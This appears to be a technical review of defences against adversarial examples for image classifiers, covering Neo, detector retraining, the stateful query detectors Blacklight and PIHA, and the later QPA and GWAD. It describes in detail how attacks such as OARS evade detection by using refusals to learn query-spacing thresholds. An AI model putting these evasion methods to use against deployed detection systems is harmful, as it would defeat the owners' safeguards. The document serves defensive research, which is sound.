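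A simplified proof in the paper shows what this filter asks of the attacker. Treat each version as a linear function, and suppose the attack misses the stolen version's ideal output by r, so that its squared loss is r². If the new version's output is shifted by D, the loss there is (r − D)² or (r + D)², depending on the direction of the shift. The difference between the two losses is therefore at least

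$$D^2-2D|r|$$

If D is 1 and r is 0.1, the difference is at least 0.8, which the filter can detect. If r is 0.5 instead, the difference is 0 when the attacker has stopped short in the same direction as the shift, but 2 when they have stopped short in the opposite direction. So a deliberately imperfect attack can get past the filter only if the attacker guesses the right direction, and a real network has thousands of possible directions.

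### How many leaks can Neo survive?

After one leak, the filter caught at least 99.3% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate. It caught fewer as the attacker collected more versions and looked for changes that fooled all of them, because such changes depend less on the quirks of any one version. On CIFAR-10, the typical difference in loss fell from 1.62 after one leak to 0.60 after seven, close to the upper end of the range for harmless images. After seven leaks, the filter caught 81% of attacks.

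Shan and colleagues counted how many leaks the system could withstand before attacks succeeded more than 20% of the time. The average ranged from 7.1 to 10.9, depending on the task and the attack. By this standard, a model counts as recovered even if one attack in five succeeds, so an attacker would need about five attempts.

They also tested trapdoors in the same role, planting different ones in each version. This defense survived only 0.9 to 1.6 leaks on average. An attacker with several stolen versions can search for weaknesses they all share, which excludes any trapdoor planted in only one. Searching this way worked far better than attacking through a cleaned copy of the network, as in the 2020 tests.

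Seven adaptive attacks on Neo did less damage. In each task, the attacker had 10% of the original training data and knew how the system worked. Some attacks tried to avoid fitting the stolen versions too closely:

- Randomly resizing the image or blanking some pixels during the search cost Neo at most one leak.
- Aiming for a lower probability of the wrong label cost at most 0.8 of a leak.
- An attacker who had worked out the filter's threshold moved each example away from its best point by just that amount. Fewer than 36% of these attacks fooled the new version, and 37% of those passed the filter, so at most about 13% did both.

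Other attacks altered the stolen versions before searching for adversarial examples on them. The most effective one tried to make each version forget its hidden images, then trained it on new ones. This reduced the number of leaks Neo could withstand by up to 1.7, from an average of 7.1 to 5.4 on CIFAR-10. Changing the stolen versions too much made the attacks fail completely on the new version.

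These are good results for the problem that Neo addresses, but they don't show that it can withstand an attacker who has the current version. Such an attacker can include the filter's score in the attack's objective. The owner must also notice every theft, because an unnoticed one gives the attacker the version in use. Each version's filter contains all the earlier stolen models, so a single later theft gives the attacker all of them. Running those models also takes time, and after seven leaks, classifying an ImageNet picture took 91 milliseconds instead of 13.

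Neo's five designers ran the adaptive tests themselves. Four of them also worked on the trapdoor defence, and their tests of it missed the weaknesses that Carlini found. The designers write that someone could probably design a stronger attack on Neo too.

### Retraining on successful attacks

An owner who doesn't want to replace the classifier can retrain only the detector. They collect attacks that got past it and train it to flag them. The attacker can then target the retrained detector, and the owner can repeat the process. Three groups tried this between 2019 and 2024 and got very different results.

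Hosseini and colleagues used the noise-based detector described above. A classifier gives each class a score, and adding noise to an adversarial image tends to raise the score of the true class. The researchers trained a small network to spot such patterns in the image's ten scores and the ten average scores for its noisy copies. At the best noise level, the network caught every ordinary attack, with a 5% false positive rate.

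They then made attacks whose scores matched the average scores of harmless images in the target class. The detector caught 1.6% of them. After retraining on these attacks, it caught 62.7% of new ones. But when the attacker added the retrained detector's loss to the attack objective, the detector caught only 1.7%.

So they repeated the process for 25 rounds, each time attacking the current detector and then training it for five epochs, or passes through the data, on 1,000 of the new attacks and 1,000 harmless images. The final detector caught 83.1% of the original imitations but only 2.9% of attacks made against it afterwards, which is lower than the 5% of harmless images it flagged. All of these later attacks also fooled the classifier. The paper gives results only for the final detector, so we can't tell whether the detector was getting better at catching new attacks in the earlier rounds.

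In *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) report instead that their detector recovered after retraining. It treats the outputs of several of the classifier's inner layers as a sequence of words and analyzes them with a network designed to judge the tone of a text. When an attacker with full access alternated between fooling the classifier and fooling the detector for 20 steps, the share of attacks caught fell to 50.67%. Retraining raised it to 93.57% after one epoch and 95.74% after five.

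The initial fall was less severe than it looks. The detector's AUC against the attack was 0.90, so it rated most attacks more suspicious than most harmless images, even though it missed half of them at its threshold. Retraining raised the AUC to 0.99, a real but smaller improvement.

*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) makes the strongest claim. Its method, RADAR, trains a full image network as the detector and leaves the classifier unchanged. For every batch of training images, RADAR uses Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent to make new attacks against the current detector, then trains the detector on equal numbers of attacks and harmless images. Before this training, the detectors had an AUC of 1.00 against plain PGD, but the orthogonal attack cut it to 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and nearly zero on house-number images and a 50-class subset of ImageNet. Afterwards, average AUCs against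 the orthogonal attack were 0.98 to 0.99.

At a 5% false positive rate, the orthogonal attack's average success rate fell from 84% to 1% on CIFAR-10 and from 98% to zero on the other two datasets. Detectors also had an AUC of at least 0.99 in most combinations where the attacker used a different classifier from the one in training.

The paper also reports that RADAR doesn't reduce accuracy on harmless images. The classifier's accuracy can't fall, because RADAR never changes the classifier. The harm to users comes from false alarms, which the reported accuracy doesn't include.

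### How strong was the last attack?

A detector trained to catch old attacks may still miss new ones, so attacks made after the final retraining matter most.

| Detector | Training attacks | Attack after the last retraining | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and colleagues, 2019 | 25 rounds of 1,000 | 50 steps, imitating harmless scores and lowering the detector's loss | 8/255 | Caught 2.9% |
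| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Five epochs | 20 steps, alternating between classifier and detector | 8/255 | Caught 95.74% |
| RADAR, 2024 | 20 epochs, with new attacks for every batch | Orthogonal and selective gradient descent | 16/255 | On CIFAR-10, at most 6% of attacks succeeded against any detector |

Wang and colleagues probably ran the attack again after each epoch, though they don't say so outright. The share of attacks that fooled the classifier changed from epoch to epoch, even though the classifier stayed the same.

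Their attack was also quite weak. After the last epoch, it fooled the classifier only 61% of the time, compared with 96% for an attack that ignored the detector. Only ten of its 20 alternating steps went towards fooling the classifier, whether or not it was already fooled. They also tried a weighted mix of the two aims, but it used only the signs of the gradients. *Fortify the Guardian* points out that this detector faced neither the selective nor the orthogonal attack. The 95.74% therefore shows that retraining stopped one particular attack, and a more efficient one might do much better.

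RADAR did face the more efficient attacks, but the paper's results suggest that these attacks weren't working properly after retraining. Every change allowed under a small limit is also allowed under a larger one, so a perfect search would succeed at least as often under the larger limit. The paper instead reports that success generally rose as the limit shrank. No detector let through more than 6% of attacks at a limit of 16/255, but the figure reached 17% at other limits. The search at 16/255 therefore missed successful attacks that were found at smaller limits.

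The step size may be part of the reason. For plain PGD, the paper uses steps of 0.03 with a limit of about 0.063, so a pixel can reach the limit from its original value in little more than two steps. If the orthogonal attack used the same steps, it would have had trouble adjusting finely enough to satisfy both aims.

As further evidence of robustness, the paper reports that the attacker's loss fell to zero within a few steps before retraining, but levelled off at much higher values afterwards. This could mean that there were few successful attacks to find, or that retraining had left the detector with gradients that don't point towards them. Researchers have found the second problem in many earlier defences, which were then broken by attacks that estimated the gradient or didn't use it.

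Tramèr's 2021 theorem gives another reason for doubt. One RADAR system on CIFAR-10 has a classifier error of 6.6%, a false positive rate of 5% and no successful attacks at 16/255. If those figures held against every possible attack, someone could in principle build a classifier that correctly classified at least 88% of images under attacks of up to 8/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 79% against attacks half that size. Classifiers may have improved since 2021, but the claim still needs stronger evidence than the published tests provide.

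The attacks explain only part of the disagreement. Hosseini and colleagues' detector used only 20 numbers as input, and an attacker who can change 3,072 colour values has plenty of freedom to make those 20 numbers look normal. RADAR's detectors use the entire image and were trained on far more attacks. If RADAR used 70% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, as the paper's split suggests, its detectors were trained on about 700,000 attacks, compared with 25,000 in the 2019 experiment. The 2019 failure is therefore strong evidence against detectors based on class scores, but weaker evidence against retraining in general.

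More recent results fall between these extremes. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also trained their 2026 detector against attacks that targeted it. It missed a little over half of such attacks at 8/255, while detectors with fixed rules missed nearly all of them. This suggests that retraining can give lasting gains, but much smaller ones than RADAR reports.

### How retraining can reopen old gaps

A detector has limited capacity, and training it on new attacks can make it worse at catching old ones. Suppose a detector has one signature and flags anything within 37 degrees of it (a similarity threshold of 0.8). The signature and ordinary attacks both point at 10 degrees. The attacker moves to 50 degrees and gets through. If the owner retrains only on the new attacks, the signature moves to 50 degrees, and the old attacks get through because they are now 40 degrees away.

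Keeping both sets in the training data solves this. The signature then settles at 30 degrees, 20 degrees from each set. But it covers only directions up to 67 degrees, and the attacker can move to 70. Each round widens the range the detector has to cover, and eventually one signature isn't enough. A larger network can learn more complicated boundaries, but the owner still has to keep training it on the old attacks or check that it still detects them.

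RADAR shows signs of this problem. It trained its detectors only on harmless images and orthogonal attacks. Most of them still recognised plain PGD, but one detector's AUC against plain PGD on ImageNet fell from 1.00 to 0.95. With that detector in place, plain PGD became more damaging than the orthogonal attack. The system's accuracy was 70.2% on harmless images, 68.6% under the orthogonal attack and 61.1% under plain PGD.

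A retrained detector doesn't necessarily forget earlier attacks. Hosseini and colleagues' detector caught more of the original imitations after 25 rounds than after its initial retraining on them, even though each round used newly made attacks. It failed because the attacker could always find new attacks that evaded it.

Training on one kind of attack can also make a detector miss others from the start. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Wang and colleagues trained a detector on DeepFool, an attack that makes the smallest change it can. The detector had an AUC of 0.95 against DeepFool but only 0.35, worse than chance, against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. A detector trained on PGD did much better overall. For tasks with many classes, Wang and colleagues recommend using detectors trained on DeepFool and PGD together. If an input is rejected when either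 detector flags it, and each has a 5% false positive rate, the combined rate could be as high as 10%. The owner would have to make both detectors less sensitive to keep it at 5%.

The owner also needs enough examples to retrain on. Against SIA, which imitates the statistics of natural images, even 2,000 examples were not enough for reliable detection in 2022. An owner who generates attacks in-house, as in all three retraining experiments, can make as many examples as computing resources allow, but one who waits to catch them in use may never have 2,000 of the same kind, particularly when the most important examples are the ones the detector missed.

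## What can an attacker learn when the only feedback is a refused query?

Most of the attackers described so far could read the classifier's inner layers, or those of a stolen copy, but someone who uses a model over the internet usually can't. They send an image, get back a label or a list of scores, and have to build an adversarial example from the answers. That takes many queries, most of them nearly alike, so the model's owner can look for near-duplicates and refuse to answer them. But each refusal gives the attacker some information about how the owner measures similarity.

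### Why black-box attacks send so many similar queries

With full access, an attacker can compute the gradient for all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image in one pass through the network. A black-box attacker has to estimate it from differences between answers. An attack called NES, after the "natural evolution strategies" it uses, adds random noise to the current image n times and weights each noise pattern by the loss that results:

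$$\hat g=\frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(x+\sigma u_i,\,y)\,u_i$$

Here uᵢ is a random noise pattern and σ sets its size. Patterns that raise the loss get more weight, so the average tends to point toward higher loss. The attack takes a small step that way, then samples again around the new image.

The attacker gets the best estimate when σ is small, so that the queries are close together, because the loss is close to linear only over short distances. Suppose the loss along one direction is z − z³, which has a slope of 1 at zero. Measured over a distance of 0.1, the slope is 0.99. Over 0.5 it is 0.75, and over 1 it is zero.

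Some attacks get only a label, not scores. They usually start from an image the model already misclassifies and move it towards the original while keeping the wrong label. HopSkipJump (HSJA) repeatedly runs a binary search for the boundary where the label changes, and the distance between successive queries in that search halves at each step. Other attacks, such as Square, try random changes and keep those that help. They need fewer queries, but their queries still resemble one another.

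Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, measured how many queries two label-only attacks needed for one CIFAR-10 example. A version of NES used 325,200 on average, and the Boundary attack, which moves along the edge of the wrong class, used 14,720.

### What stateful defences store and compare

A stateful defence keeps a record of past queries and acts when a new one is too similar to them, an event called a collision. It doesn't have to determine whether any single image is adversarial, which was difficult for the detectors in earlier sections.

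Chen and colleagues trained a small network to turn each image into 256 numbers, so that an image and a slightly rotated or brightened copy get similar numbers. Their detector stores these numbers for each account. For each new query, the detector computes the average distance to the 50 nearest stored queries and cancels the account if the average is below a threshold. They set the threshold so that only 0.1% of the training images would trigger it.

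In tests from 2019, the ordinary NES attack triggered an average of 6,377 detections before it succeeded, and the Boundary attack triggered 288. Both rates were about one detection every 51 queries. The detector needs 50 stored queries for comparison and clears its record after each detection, so it could hardly have acted sooner.

An attacker with enough accounts can continue after being detected. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found in *Blacklight* that the older detector flagged fewer than 2% of an attack's queries, and that attackers who continued after each detection succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. Blacklight therefore compares every query with those from all accounts and refuses any that closely matches an earlier one.

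Blacklight compares images quickly by using hashes, short codes that are computed from data and are practically impossible to reverse. It rounds the pixel values coarsely to remove many small changes, then hashes each short run of pixels and keeps 50 hashes as the image's fingerprint. Nearly identical images share most of their hashes. In the 2020 tests, Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries, and the Boundary attack within 40 on average, and the success rate of persistent attackers fell to zero.

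*PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) uses an image hash that blurs the picture, keeps only the hue, sums the values in 7-by-7-pixel blocks and records how each block compares with its neighbours.

| Defence | What it stores | Which queries it compares | What counts as a collision | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2019 | 256 numbers per query | Those from the same account | Average distance to the 50 nearest is below a threshold | Cancels the account |
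| Blacklight, 2020 | 50 hashes per query | Those from all accounts | About half the hashes or more match one stored query | Refuses the query |
| PIHA, 2023 | One image hash per query | Those from all accounts | Distance to the nearest stored hash is below a threshold | Refuses the query |

### Disguising the queries

Chen and colleagues also designed the obvious counterattack, query blinding. The attacker randomly alters each image before sending it, for instance by rotating it or changing its brightness, and treats the answer as if it were for the unaltered image. The attacker hopes the alteration changes the image enough to avoid a collision but hardly changes the model's answer.

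These aims conflict because an attack like NES measures tiny differences between answers, and a random rotation can change an answer by more than those differences. Changing the brightness cut the Boundary attack's success rate from 100% to 2% in 2019. It worked better with NES, which succeeded 55% of the time but triggered 264 detections on average. The best disguise came from a network trained to alter images without changing their labels. With it, NES succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections, so the attacker would still have lost 97 accounts.

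An attacker can also log their queries and redraw any disguised image that is too close to an earlier one. Chen and colleagues tried this too, but the detector measured closeness with a secret encoder, so their attacker had to guess what counted as too close using distance in pixels.

### How OARS uses refusals

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) replaced the guess with the defence's own responses. Their method, Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), adds two parts to existing black-box attacks.

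The attacker first finds out how far apart queries must be to avoid refusal. For NES, this means finding the smallest noise level σ at which the defence refuses few or no queries. If the level must lie between 0 and 1, the attacker starts by sending a batch of noisy images at 0.5, and suppose the defence answers them all. At 0.25 it refuses most of them, so the attacker tries 0.375, and so on. Ten halvings narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width. The search works as long as refusals get rarer as the noise grows.

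Some noisy images will still collide by chance. The attacker discards these and draws replacements at the same noise level until they have enough answers or reach a limit on retries. If they reach the limit first, they average the answers they have.

OARS treats the other parts of an attack in the same way. It looks for the smallest step that avoids a collision, and if the defence refuses the step, it tries a different estimate of the direction. In a binary search for the boundary, it stops before successive queries get too close together, so the attacker locates the boundary less precisely but still gets an answer.

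In 2019, Chen and colleagues calculated that an attacker who chose queries well could learn about 5.6 bits from each cancelled account, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Copying the encoder would therefore take thousands of accounts, so they thought such attacks were unlikely. But OARS needs only one number for each kind of query, not a copy of the encoder. Halving the range of possible values ten times takes only ten bits if every batch gives a clear answer.

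### How this differs from avoiding a signature

OARS keeps queries away from other queries, whereas the repulsion attacks on trapdoors keep a finished adversarial example away from a signature that represents known attacks. Most queries in a stateful defence's store are not attacks. Many are noisy copies of an image that the model still labels correctly, and nearly all the stored queries that matter came from the attacker.

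The attacker also only has to keep a minimum distance between queries, with no particular direction to avoid. They do best to stay just beyond that distance, since wider spacing makes the gradient estimate worse. The finished example can look exactly like an ordinary adversarial example, because the defence has no record of what attacks look like. But the defence stores the example once the model has answered it, so sending the same image again would cause a collision until the owner clears the store.

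### How well OARS worked

Feng and colleagues added OARS to six attacks and tested them in 2023 on 100 images per setting, with at most 100,000 queries per image. They allowed changes of up to 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1, somewhat more than the 8/255 in most earlier tests. The defences were active throughout, and the attacker didn't know whether there was a defence or which one it was. Without OARS, all six attacks had a success rate of 0% against Blacklight. The table gives their success rates with OARS, followed by the average number of queries in successful attacks.

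| Attack | What it needs from the model | Wrong label | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | Chosen in advance | 99% (1,540) | 100% (10,551) |
| Square | Scores | Any | 93% (218) | 84% (173) |
| HSJA | Label | Chosen in advance | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) |
| QEBA, a variant of HSJA | Label | Chosen in advance | 98% (1,294) | 50% (37,924) |
| SurFree, a random search | Label | Any | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) |
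| Boundary | Label | Any | 98% (3,302) | 38% (4,262) |

With 100 images, a measured rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 60%. A repeat on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images gave similar results, with NES at 96% and the other attacks between 83% and 99%. The paper reports both 98% and 86% for QEBA against Blacklight's default settings on CIFAR-10 and doesn't explain the difference. The 1,000-image test gave 97%, which supports the higher figure.

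The weaker ImageNet results matter for an owner who returns only labels. On that dataset, HSJA and QEBA failed half the time, and Boundary failed more often than it succeeded. Image size can't be the whole explanation, because HSJA and QEBA succeeded more than 90% of the time against PIHA on the same dataset, though Boundary reached only 46%. Still, an owner can't choose which attack to face, and at least one attack succeeded at least 99% of the time against every combination of dataset and defence in the main comparison.

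The attacks that estimate gradients needed to find the right spacing. When Feng and colleagues replaced refused queries but skipped the search for a noise level, NES, HSJA and QEBA still failed every time against Blacklight on CIFAR-10. SurFree, which doesn't estimate gradients, succeeded 79% of the time without that search, and the full method added only two percentage points.

Each refusal from the detector that cancels accounts loses the attacker an account, so Feng and colleagues approached it differently. They used a short test to recognise this kind of defence, then ran the ordinary attacks while switching accounts. Square needed two accounts on average, SurFree three and the others 14 to 21. In 2019, the stealthiest successful attack had needed 82. Part of the drop comes from faster attacks and part from easier conditions, since Square has access to the scores and doesn't have to produce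 a chosen label.

OARS also worked outside image recognition, though the evidence is less complete. Against a stateful defence for a malware classifier, five of the six attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time with OARS, though SurFree had already reached 91% without it. In a small test on film reviews, Blacklight cut the success rate of a synonym-swapping attack from 100% to 0%, and spacing the queries further apart raised it to 78%. That attack changed a fifth of the words on average, which a reader might notice.

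### What the queries cost

An ordinary NES attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 model takes about 900 queries, and the OARS version takes about 1,500 against Blacklight. At the 2023 commercial prices Feng and colleagues quote, $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the defence costs the attacker less than a dollar extra. The largest extra cost they report is about $18, for HSJA on ImageNet. They also used about 1,000 queries to set the search ranges for a new dataset, which an attacker needs to do only once.

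These figures leave out failed attempts. QEBA succeeded on half the ImageNet images, so an attacker would average one failure per success. If each failure used the full 100,000 queries, each success would take about 138,000 queries in total, or $138 to $207. This upper estimate is still affordable for anyone with a serious motive, but it is several times the average for successful attacks.

### Can the owner demand more distance?

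The owner can respond by also refusing queries that are less alike. Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's distance threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, so queries had to differ in more of their hashes to get an answer. False positives rose from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million images. All six attacks still succeeded more than 63% of the time on CIFAR-10, because the search for a noise level found one that spaced the queries farther apart.

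Changing how the defence compares images helped even less. The NES version of OARS succeeded 99% and 96% of the time when two other image hashes replaced Blacklight's own. When Blacklight and PIHA ran together, attacks still succeeded between 63% and 95% of the time. OARS needs no changes to attack a combined defence, because the attacker sees only whether the defence refuses a query.

The same six researchers studied the limits of this approach mathematically. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, define two rates for a defence that flags any pair of images whose features are within a distance τ:

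- The false positive rate, α_fp, is the probability that two unrelated natural images are within τ of each other.
- The detection rate, α_det, is the probability that an image x and a noisy copy x + δ are within τ of each other.

Raising τ raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate. Hooda and colleagues asked how high the detection rate can go for a given false positive rate.

They start with a simplified defence that rounds every input value to the nearest whole number and flags a query only if all the rounded values match. Each natural image comes from its own cluster around a point with whole-number coordinates, and α_fp is the chance that the image rounds to some other point. The attacker adds independent normal noise with standard deviation β to each value. An image at the centre of its rounding cell is the hardest to push out of the cell, so

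$$\alpha_{det}\;\le\;1-P\big(\max_j|\delta_j|>\tfrac12\big)\,(1-\alpha_{fp})$$

With a single input value, noise β of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 1%, the detection rate can be at most 69%. Allowing 10% false positives raises this maximum to 71%. Doubling β to 1 while keeping the false positive rate at 1% lowers it to 39%.

The effect is much stronger with many values, because the query escapes as soon as one value rounds differently. If β is 0.2, any single value rounds differently only 1.2% of the time. But among 3,072 values at least one almost certainly will, so the detection rate can barely exceed the false positive rate. The paper's final formula is too loose to show this, because it uses the chance that every value rounds differently instead of the chance that at least one does. The resulting bound is true, but for a real image it allows a detection rate of practically 100%.

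Their more general theorem drops the rounding. It assumes that distances between features are never less than K_L times the distance between the images, and never more than K_U times. If M is the average distance between two natural images, a detected query must satisfy ‖δ‖ ≤ τ/K_L. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can far exceed its average, τ can be at most K_U M/(1 − α_fp). Together these give

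$$\alpha_{det}\;\le\;P\left(\|\delta\|\le\frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha_{fp}}\right)$$

More noise increases the left side of the bracketed inequality, which lowers the ceiling. A stricter false positive rate also lowers the ceiling.

In practice the bound is high. It starts to restrict the detector only when the length of the noise is comparable to the distance between two unrelated images. That length is close to β√d for an image with d values, or about 55β on CIFAR-10. If unrelated images were 15 apart, β would have to be at least 0.27 on a scale of 0 to 1, which is very heavy noise. The assumption about K_L is also hard to satisfy. Any continuous encoder that reduces 3,072 values to 256, as the 2019 detector's does, must give some different images identical features, so no positive K_L can hold for all inputs. Blacklight's hashes aren't continuous.

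The definition of a false positive also covers only one pair of images, while a real store may hold a million. If unrelated pairs collide independently with probability one in a million, a new harmless query has a 63% chance of colliding with something in the store. An owner with many users therefore needs a far lower rate per pair than the theorem's α_fp might suggest.

The measurements are more informative than the bounds. Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and PIHA on up to a million harmless images and measured detection on noisy copies of 100 images. For both defences, catching more noisy copies always meant flagging more harmless images, and this trade-off got worse as β rose. On ImageNet, both performed poorly once β was above 0.01.

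Wider spacing also makes the attacker's gradient estimates less useful. When the researchers estimated gradients with larger β, following them raised the classifier's loss by less. They also offer a theorem for this effect, but it can't be right as printed. When β is tiny, it implies that a certain quantity almost always has about the same length as the true gradient, although that quantity shrinks towards zero along with β. The measured result doesn't depend on the theorem, and it means an owner could in principle widen the spacing until the attacker's estimates become useless. But in the test with a threshold of 0.7, false positives had more than quadrupled and the attacks still worked well.

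### Hiding the refusal

OARS depends on the attacker recognising a refusal. Instead of refusing suspicious queries, an owner could answer them with a random label or add noise to the scores, so that the attacker can't easily tell which queries collided. Feng and colleagues discuss this remedy but don't test it, and they see two problems with it.

An attacker can test for random answers by repeatedly sending an image whose correct label they know. If the model has ten classes and colliding queries get a random label, the chance of five correct answers in a row is one in 100,000, so a few repeats are enough to reveal the randomness. Random labels still make the right spacing take more queries to find, because a single answer no longer shows whether a query collided. Adding noise to the scores is weaker protection, because averaging 100 answers reduces the noise tenfold if it is independent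 and centred on the true score.

The other problem is that random labels are usually wrong. If someone sends the ten-class model the same unaltered photograph twice, the second label is wrong nine times out of ten. An attacker who only wants the system to misclassify an image has then succeeded without changing the image. Harmless users flagged by mistake are also worse off, because after a refusal they know to try again or contact the owner, but they can't tell a random label from a real answer.

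An owner who cancels accounts can hide information more safely by delaying the cancellation. Chen and colleagues suggest cancelling an account only when its number of queries reaches the next power of two, to conceal which query triggered the decision. If no user sends more than about a million queries, each cancellation reveals at most 4.4 bits. The delay may give the attacker up to twice as many queries from each account. The limit on bits would slow down someone trying to copy the encoder, but 4.4 bits is still useful to someone who needs only a minimum distance.

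### What delay is worth

Defenders can reply that a stateful defence can be useful without stopping every attack. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that researchers judge defences as if the model stood alone, when in practice it is part of a system with logs, rate limits and staff who can investigate. On this view, a collision mainly alerts the owner, who then has time to respond even if the attacker eventually gets through.

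They simulated this in 2024 with a version of Blacklight that remembered the last 50 queries and ended each trial at the first detection. The Square attack succeeded in 24 of 100 trials on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. On an adversarially trained network it succeeded in 13, and in the other 87 the detector caught it after an average of about 22 queries.

In a further test, the attacker could send harmless images between the attacking rounds to push earlier queries out of the detector's memory. With 35 harmless rounds each time, winning attacks on the hardened network took about 110 rounds instead of three, and the attacker still won only 23 of the 90 trials that the paper counts. With more harmless rounds than that, the attacker succeeded almost every time. The attacker therefore needs a good estimate of the memory's size to send enough harmless images to avoid detection without wasting time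 and money on extra ones.

A larger memory makes an attacker wait longer or spend far more on padding. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2019 that if their detector kept each query for 100 hours, an attacker who waited long enough to avoid all 97 detections would need over a year to make one adversarial example. If it instead kept the last 10,000 queries, flushing them out each time would raise the cost from about $20 to $1,500. According to Feng and colleagues, Blacklight's designers estimated that even the fastest attack would take about three years if it waited for the detector's daily resets.

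None of these estimates applies to OARS, which avoids collisions by spacing queries further apart instead of waiting. Eykholt and colleagues write that the same principles hold for OARS but didn't include it in their simulations. Judging by the query counts, the delay can be short. The extra 600 or so queries for NES on CIFAR-10 would take a minute or less at the limit of 1,800 queries a minute that Chen and colleagues cite for Google's image service in 2019.

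The stronger part of the argument is that OARS has to trigger collisions to find out where they begin, so an owner who merely refuses those queries ignores a warning. Eykholt and colleagues point out that when other researchers redesigned attacks to trigger fewer alarms, the attacks still triggered a few hundred, which Eykholt's group considers plenty for an alert defender. Feng and colleagues report how many queries their attacks used but not how many were refused, so their results don't show how conspicuous OARS would be. An attacker could also spread the refusals over many accounts, and the owner would then have to recognise a pattern across all past queries, as some defences built after OARS are meant to do.

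False alarms matter here too, since staff soon ignore a system that is usually wrong. Eykholt and colleagues ran Blacklight on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 117,577 photographs of landmarks and 4,890 voice commands, and found no false collisions. This is consistent with the 0.2% false-alarm rate that Feng and colleagues measured on a million images, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images. At that rate of growth, 2,000 false alarms among a million images would correspond to about 0.2 among 10,000. A busy service would be closer in scale to the larger test.

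Stateful defences also can't delay an attacker who sends no practice queries. In the 2019 tests, adversarial examples computed on a separately trained network raised an unprotected CIFAR-10 model's error rate to up to 74%. Chen and colleagues recommend combining their detector with adversarial training against examples from several other networks. This cut the error rate under such attacks to at most 16%, but raised the error rate on ordinary images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

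## Can a defence that studies the whole history of queries catch the adapted attack?

OARS gets past Blacklight and PIHA by keeping each query just far enough from the nearest stored query. But the queries still come from a search around one image. Defences designed since OARS try to detect that search, either by examining many queries together or by measuring similarity in a way that is harder to fool.

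### Linking queries into a graph

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, describe a defence (QPA) that records which earlier query each new one most resembles. It works as follows:

1. Hash the new image, usually by PIHA's method, and find the stored query that shares the most hashes with it.
2. Link the two, unless the share of matching hashes is below a threshold. The owner sets the threshold beforehand from 1,000 harmless images, at the 90th percentile of their similarities.
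3. Add up the similarities on all the links in each connected group of queries.
4. Pick out groups with unusually high totals, using a standard statistical test for outliers.
5. If such a group has more than 15 queries, pass it to a small neural network trained to tell the link patterns of attacks from those of harmless traffic. Refuse queries that join a group the network labels an attack.

The total in step 3 counters OARS. Suppose OARS keeps the similarity between each query and its closest predecessor at 0.3, while two harmless photographs of the same building have a similarity of 0.9. The harmless pair looks more suspicious by average similarity, but 40 attack queries have 39 links, which add up to 11.7, compared with 0.9 for the harmless pair. Spacing the queries more widely lowers the similarity of each link, but the attack still needs many queries, so the total keeps growing. An attacker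 could escape only by making the queries so different that QPA doesn't link them at all.

The 2024 tests used MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ, a collection of portraits, with attack queries making up 1% of the traffic. QPA needed about 20 queries to detect an ordinary attack, four times as many as Blacklight or PIHA, and flagged 0.04% of harmless queries. With OARS, six attacks succeeded an average of 4.08% of the time against QPA, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA.

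QPA did worse than its average against some attacks on CIFAR-10, where Square succeeded 20% of the time and QEBA 18%. Li and colleagues explain that on some images these attacks finish within ten queries, and QPA doesn't judge a group that small. Without the network in step 5, false positives in tests with HSJA rose to 5.3% on average, because harmless images sometimes form groups with high totals too.

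### The angle between successive changes

Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, look at how each query differs from the one before it. Their defence, GWAD, subtracts successive images and computes the cosine similarity between successive differences:

$$\delta_i=x_i-x_{i-1},\qquad DS_i=\cos(\delta_{i-1},\delta_i)$$

Suppose an attack sends three noisy copies of one image, x + u₁, x + u₂ and x + u₃. The image cancels out, leaving the differences u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. Random noise patterns with thousands of values nearly always have about the same length, r, and are nearly perpendicular to one another. The supplement to *Mind the Gap* uses this property of high-dimensional spaces to explain why attacks leave recognisable patterns. Here it gives

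$$DS\approx\frac{-r^2}{\sqrt2\,r\cdot\sqrt2\,r}=-0.5$$

Many of HSJA's values are indeed at −0.5, with others at 1 and −1, as a binary search along a line would produce. NES has a peak at −0.707, which the same calculation gives if the attack adds each noise pattern to the image and then subtracts it before trying the next.

The result doesn't depend on the noise length r, so an attacker who increases the noise to avoid collisions, as OARS does, leaves the angle unchanged. But a single angle isn't enough to recognise an attack, because unrelated harmless images also tend to give values around −0.5, for a similar reason, though their values are much more spread out.

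GWAD therefore sorts the last 256 values into a histogram with 201 bins and feeds it to a six-layer network trained on the histograms of known attacks. In 2025 tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it detected each of six attacks at least 99.4% of the time, on classifiers not used in its training. It was less reliable at identifying which attack it had detected. On CIFAR-10 it always detected SimBA, which changes one pixel value at a time, but identified it correctly in only 5.6% of cases.

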